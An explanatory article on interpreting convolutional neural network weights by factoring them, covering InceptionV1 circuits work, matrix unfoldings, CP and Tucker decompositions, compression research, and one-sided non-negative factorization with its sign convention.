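# Factoring the weights of convolutional layers to interpret what they compute

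## What the weights of a convolutional layer are, and why hidden layers are hard to read

A convolutional neural network is a kind of computer program for processing images. How it processes an image depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the network does its task well. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect every weight, so an obvious way to find out what the network computes is to read them. This works well in the first layer. In deeper layers, a single unit can have thousands of weights, and reading them one at a time doesn't reveal what the unit computes.

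Weight factorization reduces that number by approximating the weights of a unit, or of a group of units, with a few components, each of which pairs a mix of input signals with a spatial pattern. Much of the founding work dates from 2020 to 2022. A good part of it appeared in the online journal Distill, in a series of articles about "circuits", which are small groups of units and the weights that connect them.

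### How a convolutional layer computes its output

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes a stack of channels and produces a new stack, usually with a different number of channels, which the next layer takes as input. After the first layer, each channel records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place in the image, rather than the amount of a colour.

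To produce one output channel, the layer slides a small window, the kernel, across its input. At every stop it multiplies each input value under the window, in every channel, by a weight. It sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. In symbols:

$$y_o(p,q) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_o + \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{c} W_{i,j,c,o}\; x_c(p+i,\,q+j)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

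Here $x_c(p+i,q+j)$ is the value of input channel $c$ at a small offset $(i,j)$ from $(p,q)$, and $b_o$ is the bias of output channel $o$. With a 5×5 kernel, $i$ and $j$ each run from −2 to 2. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. $W$ does not depend on $p$ or $q$ because the layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image. Interpretability researchers therefore tend to call a whole output channel a neuron, and its value at one place an activation.

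The weights of the layer form a four-way array, the weight tensor. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives its shape as relative x position, relative y position, input channel, output channel. Fixing the output channel leaves the weights of one neuron. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a small two-dimensional map, 5×5 in the example, which is easy to draw.

The sign of a weight matters as much as its size. A positive weight is excitatory, meaning that activity in that input channel at that position increases the neuron's output, while a negative weight is inhibitory and decreases it. In hidden layers, the sign of the weight alone determines the direction of the effect, because the previous layer's ReLU has removed all negative inputs. This is not always true in the first layer of networks that subtract the average colour from the image beforehand, because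 inputs there can be negative, and a negative weight on a negative input increases the output.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows what such maps can look like in a hidden layer. One example is a neuron that detects curves of a particular orientation, whose inputs include simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer. When the simpler detector has the same orientation, the 5×5 map has strong positive weights along the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The weights along the curve are inhibitory when the simpler detector has the opposite orientation. The neuron therefore adds up short arcs in the right places and subtracts arcs that bend the wrong way. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on this understanding, and found that the result mimicked the original detectors to a significant degree. This is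 decent evidence that hidden weights can be interpreted, at least for a neuron whose weights are this orderly.

### InceptionV1 and the first-layer exception

The curve detector belongs to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the network used in most of the work on reading weights. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "mixed" layers. Each mixed layer runs several branches side by side (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, plus a pooling branch that summarizes neighbouring values) and stacks their outputs. Researchers give the layers short names such as mixed5b and add a suffix to specify a branch, as in mixed5b_5x5. The table is based on the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published. Its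 last column is the number of input channels times the area of the largest kernel.

| Layer | Largest kernel | Input channels | Neurons | Weights per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 3 | 64 | 147 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 64 | 192 | 576 |
| mixed3a | 5×5 | 192 | 256 | 4,800 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 | 256 | 480 | 6,400 |
| mixed5b | 5×5 | 832 | 1,024 | 20,800 |

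A conv2d0 neuron has 147 weights, arranged like a picture with a red, a green and a blue number at each of seven by seven positions. Rescaled to the range a screen can display, they form a small colour image of the pattern that excites the neuron. Displaying weights this way is an old and common practice. In *Looking at parameters*, a course handout, Fleuret prints all 32 first-layer filters of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and they look like edges at various angles. He calls the approach reasonable for the first layer and "far less so" for later ones.

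The row for mixed3b shows the problem. A neuron with a 5×5 kernel over 256 input channels has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights. Showing them as a single colour image would take 256 colour channels, and a screen has three. One could instead print a separate map for each input channel, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 neurons, so that branch alone would need 256 × 96 = 24,576 maps.

The network stores 800 weights for this neuron's 5×5 kernel, not 6,400. To save computation, the branch first reduces its 256 input channels to 32 with a 1×1 convolution, and the kernel acts on those 32. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together and study the product, which ignores the ReLU between them.

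### Three obstacles

As late as 2021, Voss and colleagues wrote that almost nobody looked at weights beyond the first layer. They compare the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete and exact but nearly unreadable. They give three reasons why the weights are hard to read.

First, hidden channels have no labels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that a vision network's input and output have clear meanings (the amount of red at a pixel, the probability of a class), but the layers between them do not. A reader can't interpret a large positive weight from channel 89 of conv2d2 without knowing what that channel responds to.

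The usual remedy is feature visualization, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe as generating examples of what activates a part of a network. The procedure starts from an image of random noise, measures the chosen neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce noisy images. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists common countermeasures, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step and penalizing abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The finished image then represents the neuron in diagrams, much as a readable variable name represents a memory register when a programmer reverse-engineers a compiled program. Feature visualization also works for mixtures of neurons, which matters for weight factors because each factor is a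 mixture.

Olah and colleagues argue that such a label has a causal basis, since everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. They also look at photographs that activate the neuron strongly, to check for other causes that the optimized image missed. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several different things. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and its visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork with no subtle feature in common. Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for anyone reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

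In mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They suspect that this mixing serves to save neurons, and that it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Later work on the same network supports the idea that single neurons are often the wrong unit to interpret. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set. For the layers mixed3a and mixed3b, that set had eight times as many patterns as the layer had neurons. At least some previously uninterpretable neurons turned out to contribute to interpretable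 patterns. This matters for reading the weight tensor because its channel axes are indexed by neuron.

The second obstacle is indirect interactions. The connection that explains a neuron may run across several layers, so no single weight tensor contains it. The 32-channel bottleneck in mixed3b is a mild case. Because so much information passes through so few channels, those channels are often polysemantic, and it helps more to relate the neuron to the 256 channels that feed into them. Researchers do this with expanded weights, which approximate the linear effect of one layer on a later one.

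The last obstacle is the number of weights. Voss and colleagues mostly responded by looking only at the largest ones. This leaves out a long tail of small weights, and they say they do not know how much these matter, though polysemantic neurons made them think the tail could be important. Their other response is factorization, which takes every weight into account, although a small number of components will still fit the large weights much better than the small ones.

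### Weights and activations

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had already used factorization to interpret a vision network in 2018, but they factored its activations, not its weights. The mathematics is nearly the same for both. When an image passes through a layer, the activations form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* flattens this block into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then factors the table using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in its components. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the restriction suits them. In the researchers' experience, it also made the resulting groups of neurons seem more independent and more meaningful, but they did not measure this.

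Those groups belong to one image. A different image produces different activations, so the factorization has to be redone. In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) jointly factored the input images and the activations of every layer across a whole test set, so that each image had one shared description. They trained a small digit-recognizing network on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the training data, with test accuracies ranging from 83% to 95%. A given number of components reproduced the activations of the less trained networks more accurately. They call this result very preliminary, and it concerns the test images as well as the network.

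Weights stay fixed once training ends, so factoring them requires no images, and the result describes connections that are present for every input. A component of the weights groups channels that a neuron, or a set of neurons, uses in the same spatial arrangement, whereas a component of the activations groups channels that fire in the same places. Factoring weights has two drawbacks. Weights can be positive or negative, so plain NMF does not apply to them. The weights alone also don't show how often a channel fires, and a large weight from a channel that rarely fires makes little difference in practice.

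### A large table from a few small products

The 6,400 weights of the mixed3b neuron fit into a table with 25 rows, one per kernel position, and 256 columns, one per input channel. (This is one of several possible rearrangements, or unfoldings, of a weight tensor.) Suppose that many of the columns are roughly multiples of one another, because the neuron uses many similar channels in the same way. Then most of the table is redundant. A made-up neuron with three positions and four input channels shows how to exploit this:

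| | stripes | dots | plain | blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| right | −1 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

Multiplying every entry of the column (2, 0, −1) by every entry of the row (1, 2, 0, 0) gives the left half of the table, with zeros elsewhere. The column (−1, 1, 2) and the row (0, 0, 1, 3) give the right half in the same way, and adding these two components gives the whole table. Each row is a channel factor, which records how much each channel belongs to the component. Each column is a spatial factor, a small map of where the component excites or inhibits the neuron. The neuron is now much easier to describe. Fine texture excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, while smooth areas inhibit it on the left and excite it elsewhere.

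In general, with $K$ components, the weight at position $p$ and channel $c$ is approximately

$$M_{p,c} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(p)\,a_k(c)$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th spatial factor and $a_k$ the $k$-th channel factor. For the toy table this saves nothing, since two components take 14 numbers and the table has only 12. For the mixed3b neuron, two components take 2 × (25 + 256) = 562 numbers in place of 6,400.

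Real weights never split up this exactly, but some come close enough that factoring them is worth trying. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a family of neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. It reports that most of the weights from conv2d2 to one of these neurons, neuron 110 of mixed3a, fall roughly into two categories. Weights in one category excite the neuron on the left and inhibit it on the right. Voss and colleagues claim more broadly that a very small number of components can often explain much of the variance in the weights, sometimes for a whole set of neurons at once, but they give no figures for how often or how much.

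## Ways to split the weight tensor into components

The toy example had only one neuron, so its weights had two indices, position and input channel, and fit into a table. A full weight tensor has four indices, so to factor it as a matrix, a researcher first has to decide which indices label the rows and which label the columns.

The choice of which indices label the rows and which label the columns limits what a component can mean. Each component is one list of numbers for the rows multiplied by one list for the columns. If positions label the rows and input channels label the columns, a component has to use the same mix of channels at every position, and only the strength and sign can change from place to place. If positions and input channels both label the rows, or both label the columns, they share one list, which can hold a different mix at every position. The component then no longer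 separates what excites a neuron from where it does so. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* that a convolution can be written as a matrix in more than one way, and that the choice affects what one can learn from the matrix.

### Four unfoldings

As an example, a family of six neurons, each with a 3×3 kernel over 192 input channels, has 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 weights. These neurons are like the six detectors that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* factors together. The table gives four ways to unfold the weights, and the last column shows how many numbers are needed for two components.

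| Rows × columns | Shape | Contents of one component | Numbers for two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions × input channels, separately for each neuron | 9 × 192, six times | One channel factor and one spatial factor, for one neuron | 2,412 (two per neuron) |
| Neurons and positions × input channels | 54 × 192 | One channel factor, and a spatial factor for each neuron | 492 |
| Output channels × everything else | 6 × 1,728 | A mix of neurons, and a complete 3×3×192 filter | 3,468 |
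| Channel pairs × positions | 1,152 × 9 | One spatial pattern, and a number for every pair of input and output channels | 2,322 |

The counts don't show which unfolding is best, because two components may fit the weights well in one arrangement and badly in another.

**Positions by input channels.** The toy example uses this arrangement, which gives a quick picture of a single neuron. *Visualizing Weights* recommends reducing the input channels to three in this way and displaying the three spatial factors in red, green and blue. A hidden neuron's weights then appear as a small colour image, much like a first-layer filter. The image shows whether the weights have a clear spatial structure, but reveals little about their role in the rest of the network.

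Sometimes one component per filter is nearly enough. In *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) factored the first layer of a network, which has 96 filters, each 7×7 over three colour channels. They unfolded each filter into a 3 × 49 matrix and kept only its largest component, so every filter became a pattern in shades of a single colour. They then grouped similar colours so that many filters could share one.

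Factoring each neuron in a hidden layer separately would give the six neurons in the example twelve channel factors, but the method does not make one neuron's factors comparable with another's. If two neurons use almost the same group of channels, the reader has to notice it themselves.

**Several neurons stacked.** The remedy is to stack the six 9 × 192 tables and factor the resulting 54 × 192 matrix. The neurons then share their channel factors, but each has its own spatial factor for every component. One component takes 54 + 192 = 246 numbers, so two take 492, about 1/21 of the original 10,368.

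*High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses this arrangement. The spatial factors of different neurons can differ in any way, so if they turn out to be rotated versions of one another, that is a finding about the network. The shared channel factors are an assumption, and a good one if the neurons use the channels in the same proportions. Each unrelated neuron added to the stack is likely to require more components, so the choice of family, which comes before any factoring, matters a great deal. For a hidden layer, Denton and colleagues automated a similar choice by grouping input channels with similar weights, doing the same for output channels, and factoring each block of the tensor separately. They were looking for blocks that were easy to approximate, and these may not be meaningful.

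One option is to flatten the tensor into a matrix of **output channels by everything else**. Each row is one neuron's whole filter, with positions and input channels flattened into one long list. Praggastis and colleagues prefer this matrix to a much larger one that acts on the entire image at once, because the smaller matrix matches how the layer works. The layer applies the same weights to every kernel-sized patch of the input. If each patch is flattened into a column, multiplying the matrix by these columns gives the layer's output before the bias and ReLU.

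A component of this matrix describes a pattern in a patch and how strongly each neuron responds to it. This helps identify which filters resemble one another. But the pattern is no easier to read, because this arrangement doesn't split it into a channel factor and a spatial factor. In the example, it still has 1,728 numbers, as many as one of the original neurons. Praggastis and colleagues use image optimization to find what such a pattern responds to.

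**Channel pairs by positions.** Each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own kernel, so six neurons and 192 input channels have 1,152 kernels of nine numbers each. Factoring the matrix that has these kernels as its rows expresses them all as mixes of a few shared spatial patterns. Jaderberg, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014) proposed a version of this, called Scheme 1, in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions*. They tried giving each input channel its own set of patterns but saw no gain, so they used one set for the whole layer. They also pushed each pattern towards being separable, meaning the product of a vertical profile and a horizontal one.

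The components describe the spatial patterns the layer uses, but they don't sort its channels into groups, because each pattern has 1,152 separate coefficients. This method also saves little storage when kernels are small. Nine patterns are enough to reproduce any set of 3×3 kernels exactly, but storing them with their coefficients takes 10,449 numbers, slightly more than the original weights. This unfolding is the natural choice for depthwise layers, in which each input channel is paired with only one kernel.

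### The factored layer as two smaller layers

Sharing channel factors across a family has another consequence, which makes the components much easier to study. Write $q$ for a place in the image, $p$ for a kernel position and $W_{p,c,o}$ for the weight of neuron $o$ at position $p$ and input channel $c$. With $K$ components, the factorization is

$$W_{p,c,o} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,o}(p)\,a_k(c)$$

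where $a_k$ is a channel factor and $s_{k,o}$ is the matching spatial factor for neuron $o$. Substituting this into the layer's sum, and leaving out the bias and the ReLU, gives

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{c} W_{p,c,o}\,x_c(q+p) \;\approx\; \sum_{k}\sum_{p} s_{k,o}(p)\Big[\sum_{c} a_k(c)\,x_c(q+p)\Big] \;=\; \sum_{k}\sum_{p} s_{k,o}(p)\,z_k(q+p)$$

$$\text{where}\qquad z_k(q)=\sum_{c} a_k(c)\,x_c(q)$$

The channel factor $a_k(c)$ does not depend on the position or the neuron, so it can move inside the brackets with the sum over channels. $z_k(q)$ is then a weighted sum of the input channels at a single position, and computing it everywhere is a 1×1 convolution. The second step is an ordinary spatial convolution over the new channels $z_1,\dots,z_K$. In the example, the first step takes 192 channels to two and uses 2 × 192 = 384 numbers. The second takes those two channels to six neurons with 3×3 kernels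 and uses 2 × 54 = 108 numbers, for a total of 492, as before.

A researcher can therefore study a component as they would a neuron, by computing $z_k$ on any image to see where it is large, recording how it changes as the image changes, or optimizing an image to increase it. However, the original network need not compute $z_k$ as a separate quantity, and the results apply to the network only to the extent that the factorization fits its weights.

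Some layers already have this structure by design. For example, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has a 32-channel bottleneck. The expanded weights of the branch's 96 neurons form a stacked matrix with 2,400 rows and 256 columns, or 614,400 weights. Because of the bottleneck, 32 components reproduce this matrix exactly, using 32 × (2,400 + 256) = 84,992 numbers. The only real difference between the factored version and the original branch is that the factored version leaves out the ReLU after the bottleneck.

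The neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also sit behind such a bottleneck. The article concedes that this may be part of why their weights separate so cleanly into two components, since the layer's structure is very similar to that of the factorization. It also reports similar components in networks without the bottleneck, so the bottleneck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Factoring other unfoldings of the tensor gives other pairs of layers. Factoring output channels against everything else reverses the order, so a spatial convolution onto a few channels comes first and a 1×1 convolution then maps them to the neurons. Factoring pairs of input and output channels against positions gives a first layer that filters every input channel with each of the shared spatial patterns, and a 1×1 convolution that mixes all the results.

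None of this determines the components uniquely. Any two of them can be replaced by their sums and differences without changing the weights:

$$s_1a_1+s_2a_2=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)(a_1+a_2)+\tfrac12(s_1-s_2)(a_1-a_2)$$

If $a_1$ is a group of texture channels and $a_2$ a group of colour channels, the right-hand side has one component that mixes the two and another that subtracts one from the other. Both sides describe the same neurons equally well. A method needs a further rule to choose between them, such as forbidding negative numbers in the channel factors.

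### Keeping the tensor whole: CP and Tucker

A researcher can also skip the unfolding and give each index its own vector. The canonical polyadic or CP decomposition, which also goes by the names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, does exactly this. Lebedev, Ganin and colleagues (2014), in *Speeding-up Convolutional Neural Networks Using Fine-tuned CP-Decomposition*, applied it to the full four-way tensor of a convolutional layer. With horizontal position $i$ and vertical position $j$ written separately, it has the form

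$$W_{i,j,c,o}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k(i)\,v_k(j)\,a_k(c)\,b_k(o)$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are profiles along the two directions of the kernel, $a_k$ is a channel factor as before, and $b_k$ gives how strongly each neuron uses the component. Describing the six-neuron family with two components takes 2 × (3 + 3 + 192 + 6) = 408 numbers.

That is only 84 fewer than with the stacked matrix, and the assumptions are much stronger. Each component's spatial pattern must be separable. A vertical or horizontal stripe is separable, but a diagonal line across a 3×3 kernel is not, and it takes three components to reproduce. Within a component, every neuron must also use the same pattern, varying only its strength and sign. If one neuron responds to texture on the left and another to texture at the top, they need different components even when they use the same input channels, and the shared channel factor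 then appears twice.

Denton and colleagues split the tensor less, treating position as one index, so that each component has an unconstrained spatial map, a channel factor and a vector over neurons. This takes 414 numbers in the example. They also considered splitting the map into horizontal and vertical profiles, but found that this gained them very little.

Wang, Guo and Yue (2020), in *Tensor decomposition to Compress Convolutional Layers in Deep Learning*, stress that the CP decomposition is unique under very mild conditions, which should appeal to anyone who wants to interpret the result. Factors can no longer be replaced with their sums and differences, because the mixed terms would need more products than the formula has. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CP may uncover the real hidden factors, where other methods return an arbitrarily rotated version of them. That seems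 too hopeful as a general rule. Uniqueness guarantees a single best answer of a given form, but if the neurons' spatial patterns are not separable, that answer may still describe them poorly.

CP is also harder to compute than a matrix factorization. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of components and keeps the largest, which gives the best approximation for any chosen number of components. Lebedev and colleagues note that no finite algorithm determines how many components a tensor needs, so in practice researchers try different numbers until the error is small enough. Denton and colleagues added components one at a time, fitting each to the remainder left by the previous ones. But subtracting the best single component from a tensor sometimes leaves a remainder that needs more components than the original did, so Lebedev and colleagues fitted all the components together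 and got much better approximations.

The Tucker decomposition relaxes CP's demand that each vector belong to only one component. It chooses a few vectors for each index and lets every combination of them contribute:

$$W_{i,j,c,o}\approx\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta}G_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}\;u_\alpha(i)\,v_\beta(j)\,a_\gamma(c)\,b_\delta(o)$$

The small array $G$, called the core tensor, contains a coefficient for each combination. Tucker assumes that a few mixes suffice for each index, but it allows any mix for one index to combine with any mix for the others, and the number of mixes can differ between indices. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025) describes CP as the special case in which the core is zero except where all four of its indices are equal.

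This flexibility makes Tucker harder to interpret. With four mixes for each of the four indices, the core has 256 entries, and any of them can matter. Tucker also has the same ambiguity as a matrix factorization, because one can mix the channel factors and undo the change in the core.

Compressing the spatial indices of a convolutional layer has little benefit, because each takes only three or five values. The Tucker layer that Hamreras and colleagues build leaves the 3×3 kernel intact and compresses the two channel indices, which gives a 1×1 convolution, a small 3×3 convolution and another 1×1 convolution. If only the input channels are compressed, the core holds a separate spatial map for each pair of channel factor and neuron. This is equivalent to factoring the stacked matrix, so the method in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is a Tucker decomposition that compresses only one of the four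 indices.

### Compressing networks

The people who first factored convolutional weights this way mostly wanted faster networks. Denton and colleagues had smartphones and large server clusters in mind, and published at almost the same time as Jaderberg and colleagues. Jaderberg and colleagues' Scheme 2 replaces a layer with a vertical convolution followed by a horizontal one. This corresponds to another unfolding, with input channels and vertical positions as rows and output channels and horizontal positions as columns. They fitted it by optimizing the two sets of filters in turn. *Convolutional neural networks with low-rank regularization* (2015) later showed that the best solution has an exact formula.

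Lebedev and colleagues replaced a layer with four small convolutions, one for each vector in the CP formula, and then fine-tuned the network, training it further so that the remaining weights could adapt. Doing this to two layers of a network that recognizes 36 letters and digits made it run 8.5 times faster on an ordinary processor and lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 90.2%.

Such results are weaker evidence than they may seem that the components capture what the layer does. In the first-layer experiment by Denton and colleagues, reducing the 96 filters to six shared colours raised the test error by 16.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning brought the increase down to 0.4 points, but by then the later layers had adapted to the simplified filters. The final accuracy therefore shows that a network with six colours can work well, but not that six colours describe the original network.

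Lebedev and colleagues also found that approximating one layer didn't affect accuracy even when the error was as large as 78% of the size of the weight tensor, which means the components missed about 61% of the weights in squared terms. Perhaps the missing part did nothing important for recognizing characters. A close match in accuracy doesn't imply a close match in weights, so someone who wants to explain the weights has to check how well the components fit them.

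### Do compression factors mean anything?

No study appears to have systematically tested whether people can interpret the CP or Tucker factors of a trained convolutional network. A few papers on compression do claim that factoring helps with interpretation. For example, *Compression and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Tucker Tensor Layer* (Calvi, Moniri and colleagues, 2019) argues that the training gradients of each Tucker factor reveal the relative importance of features in the data, but its method applies to the dense weight matrices of fully connected layers.

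Wang and colleagues come closest for convolutions. They trained small networks with CP layers on handwritten digits and on photographs of defects in magnetic tiles. For a network with one such layer, they plotted what each of the layer's five components contributed to the output. The component with the largest input-channel number produced almost the same pattern as the full layer, and they concluded that this number indicates how important a component is.

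This is a weak test. Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, and it concerns which component contributes most, not what any component responds to. Their images have a single input channel, so there was no mix of channels to interpret. The size of one vector isn't a reliable measure of a component's importance, because doubling it and halving another in the same component leaves the weights unchanged. With five components, the factored layer has 75 weights, more than the 72 in an ordinary layer of the same shape, so this example doesn't compress the layer.

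Hamreras and colleagues ran a more careful experiment, although on a fully connected layer. They factored one layer of a digit-recognizing network into two linked tensors and studied the 32 internal features that pass between them. For each feature, they took the 100 test images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest, and measured what share of each set belonged to its most common digit. The higher of the two shares averaged 0.83, compared with 0.93 for an unfactored control network with two ordinary linear layers of matching width. They also counted a feature as responding to a digit if its average value for that digit was more than one standard deviation from the mean. By this measure, nearly all the features in the factored layer responded to several digits.

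Both groups trained their factored layers from scratch, so neither experiment shows what factoring the weights of an existing network would reveal. Hamreras and colleagues still see an advantage in factored layers, because the layers give researchers more internal quantities to examine. They leave to future work whether examining these quantities leads to better explanations in larger models.

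## One-sided non-negative factorization and its sign convention

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* and *Visualizing Weights* require channel factors to be non-negative but let spatial factors take either sign. Both articles call this one-sided NMF and use it to choose among components that fit the weights equally well.

In matrix form, let $V$ be the unfolded weights, with one row per kernel position and one column per input channel. (For a stacked family, $V$ has a row for every neuron and position, and everything below works the same way.) After choosing a number of components $K$, one looks for the matrices $S$ and $H$ that minimize the squared error:

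$$\min_{S,\;H\ge 0}\ \|V-SH^{\top}\|^2=\sum_{p,c}\Big(V_{p,c}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(p)\,a_k(c)\Big)^2$$

The columns of $S$ are the spatial factors $s_k$, and the columns of $H$ are the channel factors $a_k$. Every entry of $H$ must be non-negative ($H\ge 0$), and $S$ is unrestricted.

### Ordinary NMF and negative weights

Ordinary NMF requires both factor matrices to be non-negative and is meant for tables without negative entries. *Learning with Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, Huang and Fu, 2021) demonstrates it on 9,394 news documents from the first half of 1998. One factor groups words such as "olympic", "nagano" and "medal", and another groups "stock", "investors" and "prices". Adding these topics in different amounts approximates each document's word counts. Nothing can be subtracted, so a topic can't represent the absence of something, which is a large part of why people find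 these factors easy to interpret.

The weights of a neuron don't fit this mould. Take a made-up neuron with the same four input channels as the earlier toy example, but simpler weights:

| | stripes | dots | plain | blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The squares of these weights add up to 20, and the four negative weights account for half of that. Multiplying two non-negative matrices never gives a negative entry, so the closest ordinary NMF can get to a negative weight is zero. On this neuron it would recover the excitation but miss all the inhibition, however many components it used.

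*Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (Green and Bailey, 2023) deals with astronomical measurements, in which noise pushes some readings below zero even though the true signal is positive. But an inhibitory weight of −2 affects the neuron as strongly as a weight of 2, so a method that treats it as noise would discard part of the circuit.

### Semi-NMF and its update rules

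Statisticians had a method for factoring signed tables well before anyone applied it to vision networks. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008, a draft of a 2010 journal article) describes semi-NMF, which requires one factor matrix to be non-negative and lets the other have entries of either sign. One-sided NMF is semi-NMF with the channel factors as the non-negative matrix.

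They motivated semi-NMF with K-means clustering, which sorts data points into $K$ groups and represents each point by the average of its group. In matrix terms, each point has a 1 for its own group and a 0 for the others. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative number in place of the ones and zeros.

For weights, the data points are the input channels, each described by its spatial map. A spatial factor is roughly a typical map, and a channel factor gives how strongly each channel follows it. In the example, K-means with two groups puts stripes with dots and plain with blurred. The group averages are (1.5, 0, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0, 1.5). They leave 2 of the 20 units of squared weight unexplained because stripes has twice the weight of dots. Semi-NMF can represent that difference in strength, so it can fit the table exactly.

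Ding and colleagues compute the factors by updating $S$ and $H$ in turn. In the notation used here, their two rules are

$$S\leftarrow VH\,(H^{\top}H)^{-1}$$

$$H_{ck}\leftarrow H_{ck}\sqrt{\frac{(V^{\top}S)^{+}_{ck}+\big[H(S^{\top}S)^{-}\big]_{ck}}{(V^{\top}S)^{-}_{ck}+\big[H(S^{\top}S)^{+}\big]_{ck}}}$$

where $A^{+}$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and sets the rest to zero, and $A^{-}$ does the same for the negative entries after removing their minus signs.

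The first rule is ordinary least squares, which finds the best spatial factors for fixed channel factors in one step. The second rule multiplies each channel number by a ratio, which is above one when raising the number would reduce the error and below one when lowering it would. The ratio is never negative, so a number that starts positive can't change sign. Ding and colleagues prove that neither rule increases the error, and they repeat the pair about 100 times.

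Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out several problems with the second rule. An error that never rises can still stall somewhere other than a minimum. Once a channel number reaches zero it stays there, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero, and the denominator can also become zero. They prefer to update one whole channel factor at a time. If $R_k$ is what remains of $V$ after subtracting all the other components, the best new channel factor for component $k$ is

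$$a_k\leftarrow\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{R_k^{\top}s_k}{\|s_k\|^2}\Big)$$

This costs about the same per round and converges considerably faster.

No known algorithm finds the best factors quickly for every table. Gillis and Kumar prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single component, although one component of ordinary NMF is easy to compute when the table is non-negative. Practical algorithms therefore start from a guess and improve it, and the guess can affect which factors they find.

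### Why the spatial factor carries the sign

The usual convention makes the channel factors non-negative and leaves the spatial factors free, though the reverse is equally possible. The reason is that the ReLU makes the inputs to a hidden layer non-negative, so a non-negative channel factor keeps $z_k$, the component's weighted sum of input channels, non-negative too. $z_k$ is zero when none of the channels in the mix is active and grows as they become more active, so a researcher can treat it as the amount of some feature at a place in the image. The spatial factor then shows where that feature excites the neuron and where it inhibits it.

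A mixed-sign channel factor can't be read this way. The mix (2, 1, −2, −1), for example, weights texture positively and smoothness negatively. It is zero both where no channel is active and where stripes and plain are equally active. Where only plain is active, it is negative, which a channel's output can't be after a ReLU. Feature visualization also works poorly for such a mix, because an image can show a texture but can't easily show that the optimization suppressed another one.

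Allowing negative values in the channel factors instead of the spatial factors changes what a component represents. The example then splits into a left component, (1, 0, 0) with channels (2, 1, −2, −1), and a right component, (0, 0, 1) with channels (−2, −1, 2, 1). Each component is now a position with a list of the channels that excite or inhibit the neuron there. This is a reasonable way to read a neuron, but it doesn't group stripes with dots. For some tables, the choice of which factors can be negative also changes how many components an exact fit needs, although Gillis and Kumar show that the difference is never more than one.

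The convention that channel factors are non-negative also ensures that a positive entry in a spatial map always means excitation. Without this constraint it might not, because reversing the signs of both factors in a component leaves the weights unchanged.

The argument for non-negative mixes is that people can interpret them. This is not evidence about the network, because the neuron's sum is the same whether we describe it with one signed mix or two non-negative ones. The argument is also weaker for networks whose activation functions let some negative values through, and for first layers whose inputs can be negative.

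### The cost of the constraint

Without sign restrictions, the example needs only one component. SVD finds the spatial factor (1, 0, −1) and the channel factor (2, 1, −2, −1), up to scale, and their product is the whole table.

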